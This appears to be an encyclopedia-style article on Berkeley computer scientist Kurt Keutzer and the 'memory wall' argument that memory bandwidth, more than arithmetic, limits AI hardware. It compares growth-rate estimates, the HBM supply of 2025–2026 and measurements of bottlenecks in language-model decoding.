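# Kurt Keutzer on the memory wall and hardware limits to AI scaling

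## Kurt Keutzer's career and his statements about AI hardware

Kurt Keutzer (born 1955) is an American computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on making neural networks use less time, energy and memory. He is a co-author of *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), by Gholami, Yao and colleagues, which argues that moving data, more than doing arithmetic, increasingly limits AI. The term "memory wall", which is older than modern AI, means the growing gap between how fast chips compute and how fast data can reach them. It also covers limits on memory capacity and on latency, the time a single request to memory takes. If the argument is right, a chip with twice the arithmetic speed may run a given model hardly any faster. Keutzer has made versions of this argument since at least 2006, mostly with co-authors.

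### Career

Keutzer finished a PhD in computer science at Indiana University in 1984 and joined Bell Labs, where he worked on logic synthesis, software that turns a description of what a circuit should do into a network of gates. His best-known program from that time, DAGON (1987), matched logic equations to standard circuit cells using methods that compiler writers had known since the 1970s. In 1991 he moved to Synopsys, which sells design software to chip makers, and rose to chief technology officer. He became a professor at Berkeley in 1998.

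There he turned to programming parallel chips. At the Gigascale Research Center, a multi-university programme that the US government and the chip industry set up, he led work on programmable systems and later on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips whose many small arithmetic units also suit neural networks. In *The Essence of System-Level Design*, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, De Micheli and colleagues count this research among the first to recognise the importance of CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface for GPUs. They worked in the same centre as Keutzer, so their assessment is not independent.

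Keutzer's group then turned to neural networks. It built SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, and spread the training of large networks over more than a thousand servers. In 2015 Keutzer co-founded DeepScale with his PhD student Forrest Iandola to develop neural networks for driver-assistance systems. Tesla bought the company in October 2019.

### Bandwidth, arithmetic intensity and the roofline

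A month after that sale Keutzer gave a lecture whose slides, *Co-Design of Deep Neural Nets And NN Accelerators*, by Keutzer, Amid and colleagues, lay out most of the concepts that the memory-wall argument needs. An accelerator is a chip specialised for neural networks, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. Its headline figure is FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations it does per second. (FLOPs, with a small s, count the operations in a task.) Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second, and it depends heavily on where the data sit. The slides give these figures, which they adapt from a 2019 Huawei presentation:

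| Where the data sit | Size | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the processing elements | Kilobytes to tens of kilobytes per element | 2,000 TB/s |
| Shared buffers on the chip | Hundreds of kilobytes to 1 MB | 200 TB/s |
| Global buffer on the chip | Tens of megabytes | 20 TB/s |
| HBM, off the chip but in the same package | Tens of gigabytes | 1 TB/s |

DRAM is the main memory outside the processor. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is DRAM that manufacturers stack and place beside the processor to raise its bandwidth. It still delivers data 2,000 times more slowly than the small memories next to the arithmetic units. If a network has 10 GB of weights (the numbers it learned in training), they are too large for any memory faster than HBM on a chip like this one. Reading them once takes a hundredth of a second, no matter how fast the arithmetic is. The links that carry data between chips or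 machines are called the interconnect.

Whether slow memory matters for a given task depends on how much work the chip does with each byte it fetches. This ratio, operations performed per byte moved from memory, is the task's arithmetic intensity. Samuel Williams, then a Berkeley graduate student, turned it into a simple rule with Andrew Waterman and David Patterson in 2009, the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(peak compute, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

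On a graph, the rule has the shape of a roof. The line rises with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat. A task under the slope is memory-bound, meaning data movement limits its speed and faster arithmetic would not help. In the lecture's example, the memory supplies 16 GB per second and each operation needs two 8-byte numbers. The intensity is 1/16 of an operation per byte, so the chip performs one billion operations per second, however high its peak is.

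The same rule can be applied to Nvidia's V100 GPU, for which the lecture lists a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. If the chip has the 1 TB/s of HBM bandwidth in the table, it must do 125 operations on every byte to reach that peak. When it multiplies one input by a large matrix of 16-bit weights, each two-byte weight is used for one multiplication and one addition. The intensity is therefore about 1 operation per byte, and the chip runs at about 1 trillion operations per second, under 1% of its peak.

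Two obvious changes raise the intensity. One is a larger batch size, the number of inputs or requests that the chip processes together, so that more of them share each load of the weights. A batch of 16 raises the intensity to roughly 16. The other is quantization, which stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. Using 8-bit weights halves the bytes and doubles the intensity.

The problem is worse for language models, which generate answers one token (a word or part of one) at a time. During this stage, called decoding, the chip has to read the weights again for every token. It also rereads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (keys and values) for all earlier tokens. Each request has its own cache, so batched requests can share reads of the weights but not of the cache.

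The 2019 lecture covered only computer vision, mostly on phones and other small devices, but the low-batch problem already arose there. A phone or a car must react to each image as it arrives, so its natural batch size is 1. Keutzer and colleagues warned that benchmarks with larger batches, which were common, give unrealistic speeds.

### The Berkeley View and the 2016 commentary

The earliest of these statements, from before the neural-network boom, is in *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* (2006), better known as the Berkeley View. In it, Keutzer, Patterson and nine co-authors listed a dozen pieces of conventional wisdom about computers that they considered outdated. One was that multiplying is slow while loading and storing data is fast. By 2006 the opposite was true. A processor could need 200 clock cycles to reach DRAM, but as few as four for a floating-point multiplication.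 The report called this the "memory wall", a term from a 1995 paper by Wulf and McKee. It used the name "Brick Wall" for the combination of the memory wall with two other limits, a power wall (a chip can hold more transistors than it has the power to switch on) and diminishing returns from finding instructions within one program to run at the same time. Single processors had doubled in speed every 18 months between 1986 and 2002, but the next doubling might take five years.

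The figure of 200 cycles against four measures latency, though, which matters less than bandwidth for neural networks. Keutzer's 2019 slides note that these networks read their data in predictable patterns, so a chip can fetch the next numbers before it needs them. Fetching early doesn't increase bandwidth. The Berkeley View also observed that bandwidth tends to improve by at least the square of the improvement in latency, so the 2006 numbers are a poor guide to how severe the memory wall is for AI.

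The report reduced most computing to 13 basic patterns. According to James Hamilton, then an engineer at Microsoft, it classified more than half of them as already memory-bound and predicted that more would follow. Its main remedy was parallelism, using many simple processors instead of one fast one. That avoids the power wall, but a hundred processors need more data per second than one does.

Ten years later Keutzer wrote a one-page commentary for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, to introduce a paper on DianNao, a family of experimental accelerators. He wrote that when a network is trained across many processors, communication between the processors quickly dominates the computation inside them. This is the interconnect side of the memory wall, though he gave no data to support the claim. For networks running inside products such as phones, he wrote that if he could persuade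 his circuit-designing colleagues to build only one circuit, it should be an energy-efficient neural-network accelerator for such devices.

His reasons were partly economic. Chip design had become so expensive that a special-purpose chip needed a wide market. Neural networks offered one because the same kind of model was winning in vision, speech and text at once. A special-purpose accelerator could also be 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient as a general processor, and he praised the DianNao designs for cutting memory transfers both on and off the chip. But he said accelerators had to be flexible, because significant new networks were appearing every month, if not every week, and one too rigid to run the variety would soon be out of date.

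### The 2019 lecture: designing network and chip together

In 2019, Keutzer told his audience that if networks already use quantization and run on a good accelerator suited to the whole family, further work on the networks alone might bring a twofold improvement. Tuning the accelerator to one application and designing the network and chip together could, he said, bring a tenfold improvement. The larger improvement therefore requires giving up some of the flexibility called for in the 2016 commentary.

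The lecture's examples do not support the two estimates equally well. Squeezelerator, an accelerator that Keutzer's group designed with Samsung, varies the order in which data move. A chip can keep the weights in its processing elements and stream the inputs past them, or it can keep each partial result in place and move the weights. Different layers of a network favour different arrangements, so Squeezelerator supports both and can switch between them from layer to layer. A one-time setup for each network fixes the choices in advance. Squeezelerator used up to 6 times less energy than chips with a single arrangement, though another slide gives the factor of 6 as a performance gain on MobileNet, a small vision network. The result is good evidence for the memory argument, because rearranging the flow changes how far and how often the data move but not the number of multiplications.

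After that, the group adapted a network of its own, SqueezeNext, to the finished chip and gained "(only)" 30%.

A test on phones found gains of similar size. The group used a search program to design one network for the iPhone X and another for the Samsung S8, with nearly equal accuracy (73.20% and 73.27% on a standard image test). The slides report that tailoring cut delay by 20–25%, but that figure seems to come from comparing the same network on two phones. When the two networks are compared on the same phone, the tailored one cut delay by 28% on the iPhone (19.84 milliseconds against 27.53) but only 5% on the Samsung (22.12 against 23.33). The gains on both phones, like SqueezeNext's, are well short of a factor of 2, so even the lower estimate looks generous for work on the network alone.

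The lecture's example for the factor of 10 was Synetgy, a joint project with the chip maker Xilinx. The group simplified an image network to run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Image networks normally rely on convolutions, which slide small filters over the picture. The new network, DiracDeltaNet, replaced every filter wider than a single pixel with sideways shifts of the data, which require no arithmetic. It also stored its numbers in 4 bits. Synetgy processed 66.3 images per second at 68.3% accuracy, 11.6 times as fast as the fastest earlier FPGA design with accuracy above 60%, which processed 5.7. Synetgy used 0.083 joules per image, compared with 0.526 for the earlier design, a factor of 6.3.

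These gains are large, but it is hard to say what caused them. The earlier designs ran versions of VGG16, an older network, with 8- or 16-bit numbers on other FPGA models. The factor of 11.6 therefore combines the effects of a better network, fewer bits and a different chip with any gain from designing the parts together. I think it shows that a tenfold gain over published designs was possible in 2019, but it doesn't show that co-design produces such a gain.

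A 4-bit multiplier with its adder needs about 700 logic gates, while a 32-bit floating-point one needs about 17,000. Using fewer bits therefore saves circuitry as well as memory traffic, which is why the lecture called support for 1- to 4-bit numbers low-hanging fruit. The lecture also reported work by Xuan Yang, Mark Horowitz and others in which enlarging a chip's global buffer from 64 to 128 kilobytes saved a lot of energy, and going to 256 saved a little more. Once the chip read each input from DRAM only once, enlarging the buffer further saved no more energy. Good design can therefore reduce memory traffic to a minimum for small vision networks. That minimum is much higher for a model with gigabytes of weights, because reading all of them even once takes a lot of energy.

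### Interviews and talks since 2023

In January 2023 the chip company SiMa.ai published *A Conversation with a Pioneer of Deep Learning at the Edge*, an interview with Keutzer by its chief executive, Rangasayee (2023). SiMa.ai had a commercial stake in the subject because it sells chips for the "edge", meaning devices outside the data centre. Keutzer, whom the interview describes as an investor in or adviser to over 30 startups, also had a professional stake in it.

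Keutzer's Berkeley colleague Pieter Abbeel had said that most computation would take place in the cloud. Keutzer thought this too simple and expected computing to grow both there and on devices. He chose devices for his own research because designers can tailor more there, and he said the lessons also apply to the cloud. He thought that even with fast mobile networks, concerns about reliability, delay, power and privacy would keep some computing out of data centres. He also expected more training on devices. For example, a phone could learn over a few nights to read bedtime stories in a parent's voice, without sending private conversations anywhere.

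In 2016 he had left open whether the field might swing back from neural networks to a broader mix of methods. Now he saw no sign of it ("Absolutely not!"). Transformers, the family of networks behind today's language models, were giving the best results in vision, audio and text. He thought the reason was partly sociological, since thousands of researchers believed in transformers and worked on making them efficient, so naturally they turned up everywhere. Anyone building a chip for the future had to plan for them. This convergence also makes the commentary easier to reconcile with the 2019 lecture, because a chip that closely fits one family of models gives up less when most applications use that family.

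In his boldest claim, Keutzer offered to bet money that any customer's network could work in 8-bit integers without losing accuracy, at a time when chip companies were arguing over 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers. He said some large companies were already debating whether to use 4 bits or 8. But he distinguished what is technically possible from what customers can manage, since reaching 4 or even 8 bits might take some of the best specialists in the world. Rangasayee replied that customers often arrive with a 16-bit network and refuse to change it. A chip maker could therefore make a serious mistake by treating Keutzer's bet, which is about what experts can do, as a forecast of what buyers will do.

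By August 2023 the group had turned to language models. In *Efficient Inference and Training of Large Neural Network Models*, a talk at an Intel developer event, Dong, Kim and colleagues (2023) named memory bandwidth as the main bottleneck and proposed quantization as a remedy. According to Ravi, who works at Intel, Keutzer was one of three speakers and opened the talk by describing the group's research focus.

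Keutzer was the sole speaker for the young professionals keynote at MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference, on 13 May 2024. He used slides by Allport, Dong and colleagues (2024), titled *GenAI Efficiency is About More than Models*. According to the slides, the growth of language models is making the memory wall worse. With short inputs, the weights take up most of the memory, and with long ones the KV cache does.

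Keutzer also suggested in the keynote that more data and more intensive training had mattered more than clever network design. He compared SqueezeNet (2016) with LeNet (1998). SqueezeNet had two more layers and about three times as many parameters, but it was trained on 20 times as many images. The 2010 GPU in his slides did 7,500 times as many operations per second as a 1998 processor. One pair of networks can't establish his claim, particularly because LeNet recognized handwritten digits and SqueezeNet classified photographs. If he is right, however, the memory wall matters more, because progress then depends on how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity a model can use.

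Keutzer advised the audience to look for improvements outside hardware. At a workshop in the early 1990s, he had offered a 20% cut in delay and power through better logic design, and the Berkeley engineer Bob Brodersen had replied that changing the application could bring a 2,000-fold improvement. Keutzer said it took him ten years to see that Brodersen was right. In 2024 he proposed "compound" systems as that kind of change. In these systems, one or more modest language models (70 billion parameters or fewer) call on search tools and other software. He expected such agents to take part in almost every business activity. Smaller models have fewer weights to move, but the documents these systems retrieve can make inputs very long. With long inputs the KV cache becomes the bottleneck, so compound systems may largely shift the memory problem from the weights to the cache.

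A search of talks and interviews up to 2026 found no view from Keutzer on AI timelines, AI risk or regulation. The closest statement it found is from a November 2024 session, where he and his fellow speakers presented AI as an aid to human translators and not a replacement for them, according to a summary in the Tsadra Foundation's *Tsadra Dharma AI Project*. Keutzer directs Dharmamitra, a Berkeley project that builds AI tools for reading Buddhist texts in Tibetan and Sanskrit.

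## Growth rates of computing, memory and model size

The memory wall began as an argument about growth rates. In 1990 John Ousterhout investigated why operating systems were not speeding up as fast as hardware, and found signs that memory bandwidth was falling behind processor speed. In a 1995 paper, Wulf and McKee argued that processors and DRAM were both improving exponentially, but processors at a faster rate, so the ratio of their speeds would also grow exponentially. Memory would therefore eventually limit performance, however small the initial gap.

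Gholami and colleagues retell the argument with an example. Suppose a program finds 80% of its data in the cache, a small fast memory on the chip, and fetches the other 20% from DRAM, so that one operation in five needs a fetch. A chip that does one operation per cycle takes five cycles to do five operations, so the arithmetic has to wait if a fetch takes longer than that (0.2 × t > 1, where t is the fetch time in cycles). Beyond that point, faster arithmetic doesn't speed up the program. With the 200-cycle fetches that the Berkeley View described in 2006, DRAM would limit a program's speed if just over one operation in 200 needed it. The example ignores the fetching of data before it is needed, and the modern version of the argument is about bandwidth rather than fetch time.

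### The rates in *AI and Memory Wall*

Gholami, Keutzer and their co-authors redid the comparison with hardware from 1998 onwards, the year of LeNet-5. They found these rates:

| | Growth per two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak compute of server hardware | 3.0x | 60,000x |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6x | 100x |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4x | 30x |

The right-hand column is roughly the two-year rate raised to the tenth power. Compute therefore grew about 600 times as much as memory bandwidth and 2,000 times as much as interconnect bandwidth.

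The figures for models cover a much shorter period, 2018 to 2022. Every two years, transformers grew 410x in size and the compute needed to train the leading models grew 750x, while the memory of a single GPU only doubled.

All these rates come from linear regressions through the points on the paper's graphs, so they depend on which points the authors plotted. The authors left recommendation systems out of the line for model size. They also left reinforcement learning out of the data on training compute, because most of its computation goes into simulating an environment and researchers have no standard one. To roughly estimate the largest model that one GPU can train, they divided its memory by six, which lowers the memory line without changing its slope. The starting point for compute matters more, because it is the R10000, a general-purpose processor, whereas the recent hardware consists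 of specialised accelerators. The 60,000x increase therefore includes the effect of changing the kind of chip.

### Why Epoch AI finds a smaller gap

In *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the research group Epoch AI measured the same trends and found a far smaller gap. Across 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, 32-bit compute doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Over 20 years, those rates would increase compute about 415x and bandwidth 29x, a gap of 14x. Sampling error can't explain the difference between this and the 600x gap, because even if compute grew at the fast end of Epoch's 90% range and bandwidth at the slow end, the gap would be only 46x.

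The disagreement comes entirely from the estimates of compute growth. Gholami and colleagues estimate faster bandwidth growth than Epoch does, which alone would make their gap between compute and bandwidth growth smaller.

Much of the difference comes from number formats. A chip can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have also had tensor cores, which are units built for multiplying matrices. Epoch fitted its trend to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and separately reported the gain from switching to 16-bit tensor arithmetic, which made a chip about 8 times as fast on average and the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, about 15 times as fast. Multiplying the 14x gap by those factors gives roughly 110x to 210x.

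Epoch AI's data now cover more than 180 accelerators, and its estimate of growth in 16-bit performance has barely changed, at 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. But its list of chips shows that the extra gain from tensor cores has grown over time. On the V100 of 2017, 16-bit tensor arithmetic was about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On the Blackwell Ultra of 2025, it was about 31 times as fast. A trend that leaves out this gain misses much of the growth that AI developers have used.

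A group at MIT put the formats and the tensor cores into one line. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and switched to tensor-core speeds as soon as a chip had them. Their reason was that the two kinds of unit compete for the same space on the chip. They found that 16-bit compute grew 62% a year. They also measured compute per unit of bandwidth directly, and it grew 32.5% a year for 16-bit numbers and 23.5% for 32-bit ones. The table extends all the estimates to 20 years:

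| Estimate | Chips | Compute per two years | Bandwidth per two years | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Server hardware since 1998 | 3.0x | 1.6x | 600x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 2.6x | 1.5x | 280x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | The same GPUs | 2.3x | 1.5x | 70x |
| Epoch AI, 32-bit | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 1.8x | 1.4x | 14x |

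The increase from 14x to 70x in the table comes from both including tensor cores and choosing a narrower set of chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues don't separate the two effects. Moving from 32 to 16 bits then raises the figure to 280x. Using only the best GPU of each year, instead of all of them, has a smaller effect, lowering 280x to about 200x.

The period seems to matter little, at least back to 2006. Epoch also looked at 1,948 general GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found nearly the same growth in compute, with bandwidth doubling every 3.64 years. That implies a gap of only 9x. The remaining difference, between 280x and 600x, is a factor of about two, and the R10000 probably accounts for some of it. Gholami and colleagues put the peak compute of today's CPUs at about a tenth of that of accelerators.

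For AI, the 16-bit estimates are closer to the truth than Epoch's 14x, because developers use tensor cores and low-precision numbers. These estimates still overstate the gap somewhat, because the same bandwidth delivers twice as many 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones. The gap is 100x to 140x, rather than 200x to 280x, when measured in operations per number delivered.

The gap between compute and memory bandwidth is largest where chip makers chose to add arithmetic for AI. At 32-bit precision, compute per unit of bandwidth had levelled off before Nvidia added tensor support in 2020, partly because HBM had raised bandwidth. At 64-bit precision, which scientists need and AI mostly doesn't, the ratio has grown slowly, and it has even fallen slightly on GPUs with few 64-bit units. Some of the added arithmetic came from using fewer bits per number, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible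 that the number of bits can keep falling. If they are right, the ratio may grow more slowly from here.

The growth rate of interconnect bandwidth depends on which link is counted. PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, went from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, or about 1.3x every two years. Nvidia's NVLink gave the H100 900 GB/s, which is growth of about 1.8x every two years from the 2011 PCIe figure. The 1.4x in *AI and Memory Wall* lies between these two rates.

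### The forecast about training larger models

Gholami and colleagues argued that model size could not keep growing 410x every two years. They wrote that this growth, combined with the widening gap between compute and bandwidth, would "soon make it very challenging to train larger models" because the cost would be exponentially higher.

They were right that the growth in model size could not last. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. If model size had kept growing 410x every two years, its successor in 2022 would have had 72 trillion. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that the largest current systems have around one trillion parameters or more, relying on reports because companies rarely disclose the figure.

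The 410x figure may also have been too high even for the boom years. Patel and Singh describe growth of more than 1,000-fold over roughly five years, or about 16x every two years. The Purdue engineer Kaushik Roy, in *AI is hitting a wall*, gives 5,000-fold over four years, or about 70x every two years. These estimates differ too much for any of them to be strong evidence in an argument about hardware.

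Training compute has not stalled, however. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that it has grown 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. That is 25x every two years, far below 750x, but it compounds to about 10,000x over the whole period. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year, so the forecast was right that costs would rise exponentially. If "very challenging" meant that developers would soon have to stop scaling up their training runs, the forecast was wrong, at least up to late 2026. The paper gave no date for "soon", so the forecast is hard to judge more strictly.

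Developers kept scaling partly by training on more data instead of enlarging the model. Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version, so the newer model's weights took up no more memory. Patel and Singh estimate that the training data grew from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, and that compute rose about 7.5x. Perhaps memory limits pushed developers in this direction, but the growth rates also fit another explanation. Research in 2022 had shown that many models were too large for the amount of data they learned from, which gave developers a good reason to stop enlarging them even with unlimited memory.

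Developers also used more chips. Each extra chip adds its own memory and bandwidth, which a trend for single chips can't show, although the chips then have to exchange data over the slower interconnect. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown 4.1x a year, compared with about 3.3x a year for total computing capacity. These estimates give no sign that bandwidth is steadily falling behind computing capacity across the world's stock of AI chips. However, the evidence is weak, because a running total that starts near zero grows very fast at first, and the two series may not start from comparable bases.

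### Memory supply in 2025 and 2026

Memory bandwidth has become expensive. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Venkat Somala, 2026) estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The share for logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed near 13%. HBM spending by the four designers it covers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. Chip designers already spend nearly five times as much on memory as on logic, so they are not neglecting it.

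Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has outgrown supply. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) estimated that HBM demand grew by more than 130% in 2025 and would grow by more than 70% in 2026. AI chips used more than 90% of HBM output in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and prices spiked in early 2026. Manufacturers can't simply switch other memory lines to HBM, because it needs three to four times as many silicon wafers per bit as DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes manufacturers as struggling to expand fast enough, and reports that OpenAI made agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that the HBM shortage will last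 until at least the end of 2027.

Patel and Singh take the shortage as a strong signal that memory has become the binding constraint, both economically and technically. The economic claim is well supported, but the technical one doesn't follow, because a shortage concerns how many memory chips factories can make, while the memory wall concerns how fast each chip delivers data. If factories doubled their output, prices would fall, but a given GPU would read its weights no faster. The shortage does make it slower and more expensive to get around the wall by buying more chips.

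### What a wider gap does to a given task

Gholami and colleagues write in their abstract that memory is already the primary bottleneck for AI applications, particularly in serving (running models for users), but in their conclusion they write that it "will soon" become the main limit on serving. Growth rates can't show which is right, because the effect of a wider gap between computing and memory performance depends on the task's arithmetic intensity.

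Two Nvidia chips show how. The P100 of 2016, in the version for Nvidia's DGX Station, had a 16-bit peak of 21 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 0.73 TB/s, so it needed about 29 operations per byte to reach its peak. The H100 has a peak of 990 trillion and 3.3 TB/s, and needs 300. The roofline rule gives these speeds, in trillions of operations per second:

| Operations per byte | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | Speed-up |
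|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73, memory-bound | 3.3, memory-bound | 4.5x |
| 100 | 21, at peak | 330, memory-bound | 16x |
| 1,000 | 21, at peak | 990, at peak | 47x |

A task with one operation per byte, such as answering a single request with 16-bit weights, was memory-bound on both chips. The tenfold wider gap did not slow it down, but it sped up only as much as bandwidth did. A task with 1,000 operations per byte was unaffected. Only the middle task became memory-bound between 2016 and 2022, and it still became 16 times as fast. Finding out which row a real model belongs in requires measurement, which Gholami and colleagues also did for a few small models.

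Peak compute can also understate progress in running models. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips on their arithmetic, their memory and the links between them. Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6x in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6x. This supports the view that arithmetic is a poor measure of capacity to serve models, but it also suggests that memory and the links between chips have recently been improving quickly.

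Slower hardware gains do not necessarily mean slower progress in AI, and the evidence so far points against a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models generate long chains of tokens before they answer, so much of the recent progress has come from more decoding, the stage that the memory wall should hinder most if the argument is right.

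## Measurements of what limits a running language model

Gholami and colleagues profiled three small transformers on an Intel Gold 6242, a server CPU, to see what limits a running model. Google's BERT-Base and BERT-Large (2018) are encoders, which read a whole text at once, for example to classify it. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is a decoder, which writes text one token at a time. The GPT-2 they tested had the same dimensions as BERT-Base, so the two do about the same amount of arithmetic on a text of a given length. Yet GPT-2 was the slowest at every length, even though BERT-Large has twice as many layers.

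A longer report by much of the same team, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference*, gives the figures for a text of 512 tokens:

| | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 97 billion | 0.42 billion | 231 |
| GPT-2 | 92 billion | 46 billion | 2 |

GPT-2 moves about 110 times as much data as BERT-Base while doing slightly less arithmetic. Each model has about 85 million weights in its layers, or 85 MB at 8 bits per weight. BERT-Base loads a layer's weights once and applies them to all 512 tokens, multiplying one matrix by another. GPT-2 must finish each token before starting the next, so it multiplies the matrix by a single vector and uses each weight once per load. It therefore loads the 85 MB 512 times, which accounts for 44 of the 46 billion bytes it moves. Most of the rest is the KV cache.

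The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. The team measured only the running time and calculated the operations and bytes, assuming 8-bit values and a batch size of 1. They did not vary the bandwidth, so other costs of making 512 separate passes through the model could account for some of the delay. The models are also very small by current standards, and GPT-2 started without a prompt, so all of its work was decoding. The problem is probably worse on a GPU than on the CPU the team used, because a GPU has far more arithmetic capacity to leave idle.

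Gholami and colleagues limit their conclusion to low batch sizes. They concede it may not hold for large batches, or for tasks such as summarizing long documents, where much of the work is processing the prompt. In both cases the chip multiplies matrices by matrices again.

Later calculations support the point about prompts. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a survey with Keutzer as last author, applied the roofline model to Llama-2-7B on Nvidia's A6000 GPU, with 2,048 tokens and 16-bit numbers. While the model processes a prompt, its weight multiplications do more than 1,000 operations per byte and can run at the chip's peak of 155 trillion operations per second. In decoding, the same multiplications do one operation per byte and run at 0.77 trillion operations per second, or 0.5% of the peak.

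### Why batching helps less with long texts

A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second and has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth needs to do 250 operations per byte loaded to stay busy. With 8-bit weights, decoding a single request does two operations per byte, so at batch size 1 the chip runs at 8 trillion operations per second, 0.8% of its peak. Each additional request in the batch adds two operations per byte, so a batch of 125 reaches the 250 needed to keep the chip busy.

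That calculation leaves out the KV cache. If the weights take up W bytes and each user's cache takes up K, a decoding step for B users reads W + B × K bytes and produces B tokens, which is W/B + K bytes per token. A larger batch reduces the first term but not the second, since users can't share a cache.

The second term can be large. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia, put the cache of Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta, at 15.75 GB for one user with a context (prompt and answer so far) of 64,000 tokens. They calculate that serving 32 such users takes 881 GB of memory, of which 504 GB is cache and the remaining 377 GB is weights. From these figures, the traffic for each token is:

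| Batch size | Weights | KV cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 377 GB | 15.75 GB | 393 GB |
| 32 | 11.8 GB | 15.75 GB | 27.5 GB |
| 125 | 3.0 GB | 15.75 GB | 18.8 GB |

Cached data does allow some reuse within a single request. In many recent models, several parts of the attention mechanism (the step in which a new token looks back at earlier ones) share the same keys and values. In *AMMA*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give 32 operations per byte for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8-bit numbers. If that figure also applies to Llama 405B, a batch of 125 does 67 operations per byte overall, and the example chip runs at 27% of its peak instead of 100%. Adding more users brings the overall figure closer to 80 operations per byte but never above it, so no batch size could keep the chip fully busy.

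With a context of 4,000 tokens, the cache is only a sixteenth as large and a batch of about 175 reaches balance. Whether large batches escape the memory wall therefore depends on how long the texts are. Davies and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, which becomes limited by arithmetic when the batch is large and the context is short. However, the context can need to be very short. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) analyses two small models that run the same layers several times for each token. At 1,024 tokens they stay memory-bound at every batch size, and a large enough batch could make them limited by arithmetic only below about 200 tokens.

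These are all calculations, but *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of an H100's activity while it ran four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 256 raised the output of OPT-2.7B from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. That is a 34-fold gain, compared with 256-fold if output had grown in proportion to batch size. The usual explanation for such a plateau, which Yuan and colleagues had assumed, was that the chip had run out of arithmetic capacity.

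The recordings suggest that memory is the limit instead. At the largest batch that fitted, attention used 93–96% of the available memory bandwidth in all four models, and in OPT-1.3B it still did only 0.5 to 1 operation per byte. Attention's share of OPT-1.3B's decoding time rose from about 5% at small batches to over 40% at large ones. On this evidence, Gholami and colleagues conceded more than they needed to.

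Memory bandwidth was only part of the explanation. With OPT-1.3B at large batches, the GPU spent up to 30% of the decoding time waiting for the CPU. Running two copies of the model side by side, each with a smaller batch, raised output by 34%, which could not have happened if the memory had been busy all the time. These older models also don't share keys and values the way Qwen3 does, so their attention does much less arithmetic per byte than that of most current models.

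### Does decoding use the bandwidth it has?

If bandwidth is the only limit, a decoding step should take as long as reading the weights and the cache once. Two studies from 2026 tested how close an H100 comes to that time at batch size 1, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Yu and colleagues profiled the attention part of Qwen3-235B on long texts. It used over 90% of the GPU's memory bandwidth but under 5% of its compute. The GPU still drew 693 watts, close to its 700-watt rating. They trace much of that power to the on-chip cache and to moving data around the chip. A memory-bound GPU can therefore draw about as much power as a fully used one.

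Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed whole decoding steps for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, using contexts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. For Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context, the L4, a cheap card with 0.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, reached 81% of the speed that its bandwidth allows. The H100, with 3.35 TB/s, reached 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast.

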